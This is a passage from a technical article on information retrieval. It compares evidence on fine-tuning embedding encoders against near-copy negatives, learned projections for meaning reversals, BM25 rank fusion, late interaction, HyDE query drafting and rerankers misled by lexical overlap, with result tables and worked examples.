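Researchers at the database company Redis tested the same trade-off on ordinary text in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*. They fine-tuned four encoders on 100,000 examples from Natural Questions, then fine-tuned fresh copies on those examples plus 23,857 more whose negatives were near-copies with a different meaning. The near-copies added or removed a negation, reversed a spatial relation, or swapped roles, such as by changing "the dog bit the man" to "the man bit the dog". The table gives the average nDCG@10 on NanoBEIR, a smaller version of BEIR.

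| Encoder | Ordinary fine-tuning | With near-copies as negatives | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.439 | 0.401 | −8.7% |
| MiniLM-L12 | 0.467 | 0.424 | −9.2% |
| GTE-Small | 0.481 | 0.442 | −8.1% |
| GTE-ModernBERT-base | 0.543 | 0.324 | −40.3% |

Tuning for precision cut retrieval accuracy by 40% in one of the four encoders and by 8% to 9% in the other three. The press reported the 40% loss as the study's general result. The tuning did lower the similarity scores that the encoders gave to sentences with a reversed negation or spatial relation, but the improvement for swapped roles was less clear.

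The paper has a geometric argument for expecting a loss, adapted from work on image-and-text models. Suppose the vector for a phrase made of $x_1$ and $x_2$ has to stay close to the vectors of both parts and away from everything else. Its best position is then approximately

$$e(x_1x_2)\approx\frac{e(x_1)+e(x_2)}{\lVert e(x_1)+e(x_2)\rVert}$$

Adding word vectors gives the same result in any order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same embedding. Separating them means giving up some of the closeness that makes topic search work. This argument describes an ideal arrangement of vectors, and it doesn't establish how much of that closeness a real encoder must lose.

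The training recipe probably accounts for some of the loss. In each added example, the correct result was the query sentence itself, which already has a cosine of about 1 with the query. Such examples teach an encoder to push near-copies away, but not which passage answers a question. Myntti and colleagues used query-side negatives alongside real questions and answer passages, and found large gains against paraphrases with little change in ordinary retrieval. So a loss of 8% is not inevitable, and 40% looks like an outlier.

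Specialised training can reduce general ability even without near-copies. *Test-Time Optimization of Query Embeddings with Ranking Aware Reward Maximization* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B on one task, SKILLRET, raised its nDCG@10 there from 52.24 to 66.21 but lowered its average over 15 MTEB tasks from 49.90 to 45.42. The researchers then kept the fine-tuned model fixed and adjusted only each question's vector at search time, which raised the MTEB average to 53.42, higher than before the fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's passage vectors could evidently still support a good ranking, and much of the loss came from where the encoder placed the questions. This agrees with Wikum and colleagues' finding that a good question vector usually exists even when the encoder fails to produce it. Adjusting the vectors requires extra computation for every search.

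### Projections for reversed meanings

A cheaper form of retraining leaves the encoder alone and adds a small matrix after it. Karim (2026), in *Small Learned Projections for Semantic-Reversal-Aware Retrieval with Spectral Acceleration*, took the 1,024-number vectors of the encoder E5-Large-v2 and multiplied them by a learned matrix that reduces them to 11 or 32 numbers. Each training case has a statement $A$, a trap $B$ that reverses it with a small edit, and a paraphrase $C$. One example is a dose of 500 mg of metformin, where the trap gives 5,000 mg. The main part of the loss is

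$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(A,B)-\cos(A,C)+m\big)$$

where the cosines use the shortened vectors and $m$ is a margin of about 0.1. The loss is zero once the paraphrase beats the trap by that margin. A further term keeps the similarities among other documents close to what they were.

Karim built about 300 cases in each of four fields: law, medicine, patents and finance. In searches of roughly 5,000 documents with the original vectors, the trap reached the first ten results in 81% to nearly 100% of cases. With the projection, the trap never reached the first ten, even among 100,000 documents, and the paraphrase stayed there in 93% to 99% of cases.

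Those are the cases the matrix was trained on, and it has 11,264 or 32,768 adjustable numbers for about 300 of them. When Karim applied each projection to the other three fields, the trap was in the first ten results for 30% to 85% of cases. When he reworded the legal queries and left the documents alone, the projection still kept out nearly all the traps but found the paraphrase only 79% of the time. According to the paper, new statements of the same type need a new round of training, so the method is not a general repair. Training takes about 90 seconds on an ordinary processor, though, so the method could suit a company with a short list of clauses it must never confuse.

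The result is still some evidence about the single vector, because a projection can't add information. The encoder's vectors for a statement and its reversal must already differ in some usable way. With only a few hundred pairs, though, a matrix could amplify small differences that have little to do with meaning.

### What BM25 adds to a dense retriever

Hybrid search runs a dense retriever and BM25 on the same question and merges the two lists. A common way to merge them is reciprocal rank fusion, which ignores the scores and uses only the ranks:

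$$\mathrm{RRF}(p)=\frac{1}{k+r_{\text{dense}}(p)}+\frac{1}{k+r_{\text{BM25}}(p)}$$

Here $r$ is the passage's rank in each list, and $k$ is usually 60. A passage missing from a list scores nothing for that list. The next table uses invented ranks to show the method on the bridge question and on a question with a rare name, which DPR got wrong in Sciavolino and colleagues' tests.

| Question | Passage | Dense rank | BM25 rank | Fused score |
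|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where was Arve Furset born? | His biography | 40 | 1 | 1/100 + 1/61 = 0.0264 |
| Where was Arve Furset born? | Another person's biography | 1 | not listed | 1/61 = 0.0164 |
| Why did the bridge collapse? | Passage A (name, length, date) | 1 | 1 | 1/61 + 1/61 = 0.0328 |
| Why did the bridge collapse? | Passage B (the twisting) | 2 | not listed | 1/62 = 0.0161 |
| Why did the bridge collapse? | A passage on the bridge's tolls | 40 | 40 | 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.0200 |

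Fusion repairs the Furset question, because BM25 brings back the biography that the dense retriever had buried.

Fusion makes the ranking worse on the bridge question. BM25 doesn't list B because B shares only "the" with the question, so B drops from second place to below the passage on tolls. Any passage in the top 63 of both lists would outrank B. Even if the dense retriever had ranked B first and A second, A would still score higher after fusion, 0.0325 to 0.0164. When A leads both lists, it stays first under any positive weights.

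Karim makes a similar argument about reversed meanings, without testing it. A statement and its reversal differ by a word, so BM25 gives them nearly the same score. It ranks a paraphrase below the reversal, because the reversal repeats almost every word of the query and the paraphrase doesn't.

Tian and colleagues tested a hybrid that used a weighted sum of scores rather than rank fusion. The best mixture for Qwen3-Embedding-4B was nine parts dense to one part BM25. It put the right table first for 21.5% of questions, compared with 17.2% for the dense model alone, a difference of nine questions. However, they chose the weights on the test questions, and the hybrid did no better than chance within the right group. TCR-Bench is a hard test for hybrid search because its rewording leaves BM25 almost nothing to match.

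### What late interaction keeps and loses

Late interaction avoids dilution by giving a rare name its own vector. On TCR-Bench, the best of three late-interaction models ranked a table from the right group first for 76.6% of questions, more often than any dense model. When it did, the table was the right one only 22.5% of the time, which is about chance.

Late interaction is weak here because it takes the maximum similarity for each question token separately. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" score high against each other because every token in one has a close match in the other. The formula also doesn't penalise a passage for containing an extra "not". Context changes the token vectors somewhat, but not enough. The Redis researchers found that late interaction was the best reranker on NanoBEIR when the encoder stayed fixed, but it gave near-copies with a different meaning almost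 the same score as an exact match.

Keeping the whole grid of similarities between the query's tokens and the candidate's worked better. When two sentences match word for word, the high values lie along the grid's diagonal, but if the dog and the man have changed places, some of them lie off it. A small neural network, trained on this grid together with the encoder, gave much lower scores to 5,964 near-copies that it hadn't trained on. These had the same three kinds of edit as the training pairs, so the result doesn't show that the network would reject a passage like A, which isn't a near-copy of anything.

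Storing one vector per table row helped on TCR-Bench, but the benefit depends on the table's layout. When Tian and colleagues swapped the tables' rows and columns, the facts about one supplier no longer shared a vector, and the method's score with the 0.6B model fell from 26.3% to 15.3%.

### Searching with a drafted answer

Query rewriting changes the question instead of the retriever. With HyDE, the drafted answer to the bridge question might be "The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed when wind caused its deck to twist until the cables broke." Of its ten content words, passage B contains four ("wind", "deck", "twist" and "cables") and passage A contains three. Of the original question's four content words, B contains none and A contains three. The draft adds words that match B and makes the bridge's name a smaller share of the query.

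Searching with an answer drafted by a language model works only if the draft is roughly right. If the model guesses that an earthquake brought down a bridge, the search will favour passages about earthquakes, and the reader model may then find apparent support for the guess. Avigad and colleagues found that dense retrievers are already biased towards expected answers, and a drafted answer puts the expected answer into the query. For questions about a company's records, the model has no information to base a draft on, so it has to make up the details.

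Tian and colleagues tried this idea with tables. A language model drafted a table that might answer each question, and the system searched with that table. All three Qwen embedding models did worse. With the 8B model, the right table ranked first for 15.3% of questions, down from 18.2%, and a table from the right group ranked first for 56.5%, down from 67.0%. The paper describes the gains from this and a related method as limited, but its figures for drafted tables show a loss. It attributes the problem to structure that the language model invented in the drafts.

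Answers drafted by a language model helped COCO-DR on ColDeR's combined test, and GPT-4's query expansions helped on BRIGHT. The questions in those tests concern public facts or general reasoning, so a language model can often guess the answers. Both methods also require a call to the language model before each search.

### Rerankers that follow shared words

Rerankers could in principle check whether a passage contains an answer, but off-the-shelf ones often don't do this well. *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities* (Hagström, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared six of them with BM25 on three datasets. For Natural Questions, the candidates were passages from one Wikipedia page. LitQA2 has questions about biomedical papers. DRUID has 875 fact-checked claims, each with about four web passages, about two of which contain enough evidence to judge the claim.

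The table gives the percentage of queries for which each method ranked a correct passage first. The last column covers only the one-fifth of DRUID claims where a wrong passage had a clearly higher BM25 score than any correct one.

| Method | Natural Questions | LitQA2 | DRUID | DRUID, wrong passage overlaps more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 46 | 67 | 66 | 0 |
| Jina turbo | 56 | 61 | 69 | 13 |
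| Jina base | 68 | 65 | 65 | 18 |
| Cohere | 65 | 76 | 68 | 10 |
| BGE | 68 | 78 | 73 | 24 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83 | 51 | 72 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 50 | 73 | 32 |

On DRUID the best rerankers beat BM25 by only seven points, and one lost to it. BM25 scores zero in the last column because of how the researchers chose those claims. In that column, where a wrong passage shared more words with the claim, all six rerankers did worse than picking a passage at random, which would be right roughly half the time. The GPT-4o models scored low on LitQA2 for a different reason, since each question there has about 145 candidate passages and the models had to rank them in batches.

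The wording of the query seems to have been part of the problem. In the main test, the rerankers received only the claim as the query, and a passage that repeats a claim is relevant to it. When Hagström and colleagues changed the query to name who had made the claim and ask whether it was accurate, GPT-4o's score rose from 73% to 83%, though most of the other rerankers gained less. Adding page titles to the passages helped mainly on Natural Questions, where it raised Cohere's score from 65% to 77%.

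Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in a cross-encoder on their eight themes with keyword-stuffed distractors. Reranking improved the answer's average rank only from 2.88 to 2.63, and the distractors stayed near the top. The same reranker improved results on all three of their public collections, raising nDCG@10 on SciFact from 0.642 to 0.716. Good results on a public benchmark are therefore a poor guide to how a reranker will handle lexical distractors. Liu and colleagues suggest labelling about 30 questions from one's own archive before choosing a reranking method. When they simulated this with their own method, which helps on stuffed documents and hurts elsewhere, the sample led to the right decision at least 95% of the time.

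BM25 scored all the Natural Questions candidates in half a minute on a laptop. The smallest Jina model took 3 minutes on a graphics card, BGE took 42 minutes on a much faster card, and GPT-4o took more than two hours through a commercial service.

### Reranking for answerability

Rerankers did far better on TCR-Bench. Tian and colleagues reordered the ten highest-ranked tables from Qwen3-Embedding-8B with a cross-encoder, with a language model that gave a yes or no for each table, and with a language model that ranked all ten together. The table compares these results with those of the other remedies, in percent.

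| Method | Right group first | Right table first | Right table, given right group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retrieval, 8B | 67.0 | 18.2 | 27.1 |
| Drafted table, 8B | 56.5 | 15.3 | 27.1 |
| Late interaction, best of three | 76.6 | 17.2 | 22.5 |
| Dense retrieval with BM25, 4B | 68.9 | 21.5 | 31.2 |
| One vector per row, 8B | 69.4 | 28.2 | 40.7 |
| Fine-tuned 0.6B model, on its training questions | 71.3 | 49.3 | 69.1 |
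| Language model orders ten tables | 77.0 | 45.0 | 58.4 |
| Language model judges each of ten tables | 76.1 | 53.6 | 70.4 |
| Cross-encoder scores each of ten tables | 76.6 | 57.4 | 75.0 |

The cross-encoder and the dense retriever both have 8 billion parameters and started from the same pretrained model, so size can't explain the jump from 18.2% to 57.4%. The gain comes either from processing the question and table together or from the different training that goes with it, and the comparison can't separate the two. Still, the cross-encoder had no training on these tables, and it beat a dense model trained on the test questions. Among the remedies, this result is the best evidence for the single-vector view, at least for the version that attributes the failure to encoding a passage without the question.

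The result doesn't show that reranking fixes lexical traps, because overlap here favours neither the right table nor its siblings, and the reranker only has to check the contents. Rerankers did badly in DRUID and in Liu and colleagues' themes, where the wrong passage shares more words with the query than the right one does. The method also uses many tokens here, since ten tables of 6,500 to 7,800 tokens each come to between 65,000 and 78,000 tokens for every question.

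Rashid and Kellis tested the harder condition, in which the near-copies have more surface similarity to the query than the right answer does. They gave three language models the ten candidates and a prompt to ignore shared wording and choose the candidate that needs the same method as the query. The next table gives the percentage of the possible improvement in Hit@1 that each model achieved.

| Test and source of the candidates | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GLM-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
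|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, hard variants, Gemini embeddings | 44.4 | 10.5 | 5.4 |
| Mathematics, hard variants, Qwen embeddings | 41.0 | 18.1 | 6.7 |
| Household tasks, Qwen embeddings | 42.6 | 68.5 | 46.3 |
| Household tasks, Gemini embeddings | 45.5 | 75.8 | 43.9 |

On the easy mathematics variants, Claude Haiku 4.5 closed 58% to 63% of the gap and GLM-5.2 only 10% to 12%. Every combination closed some of it, from 5% to 63% in mathematics and from 43% to 76% on the household tasks. No model was best throughout, so a reranker's good result on one collection is a poor guide to how it will do on another. Asking Gemini to reason step by step roughly doubled its gain on the easy variants and halved it on the hard ones.

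Some of the gain in mathematics may come from memorization. When the candidates came from the Gemini embeddings, the Gemini reranker's improvement on the hard variants was 19.8 points larger for problems from famous competitions than for the rest. The improvement was also larger for famous competitions in the other five combinations of reranker and candidates, but each of those differences could be due to chance. A Gemini model also wrote the variants, which may have given the Gemini reranker an advantage.

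Most of the remaining errors on the household tasks were mild, since 72% to 88% of them were records of the right task type that counted as wrong only because they involved the same object as the query.

### Passages the first stage leaves out

A reranker can only reorder the passages it is given. On the hard mathematics variants, the Qwen embeddings put the right answer in the top ten for 21.0% of queries. Reranking with Gemini put it first for only 8.6% of all queries, or 41% of those where it was in the top ten.

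Passing more candidates to the reranker raises the best accuracy it can reach, but computation grows in proportion. Tian and colleagues measured the gain with the 0.6B embedding model and a cross-encoder of the same size. The cross-encoder ranked the right table first for 29.7% of questions when it scored five tables, 35.9% with ten, 45.9% with fifty and 50.7% with every table. Even then, this small reranker failed on about half the questions, so the retriever and the reranker both contribute errors.

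Hybrid search and reranking compensate for each other's weaknesses, since BM25 can supply a passage the dense retriever missed and a reranker can demote a distractor that BM25 ranks highly. But fusing the lists before choosing which passages to rerank can remove a good candidate. In the bridge example, the dense retriever ranked B second, and rank fusion could put dozens of passages that name the bridge above it, so a system that reranks only the first 20 fused results might never pass B to the reranker. Taking the first ten results from each list instead would keep B among the candidates without giving the reranker more passages to score.
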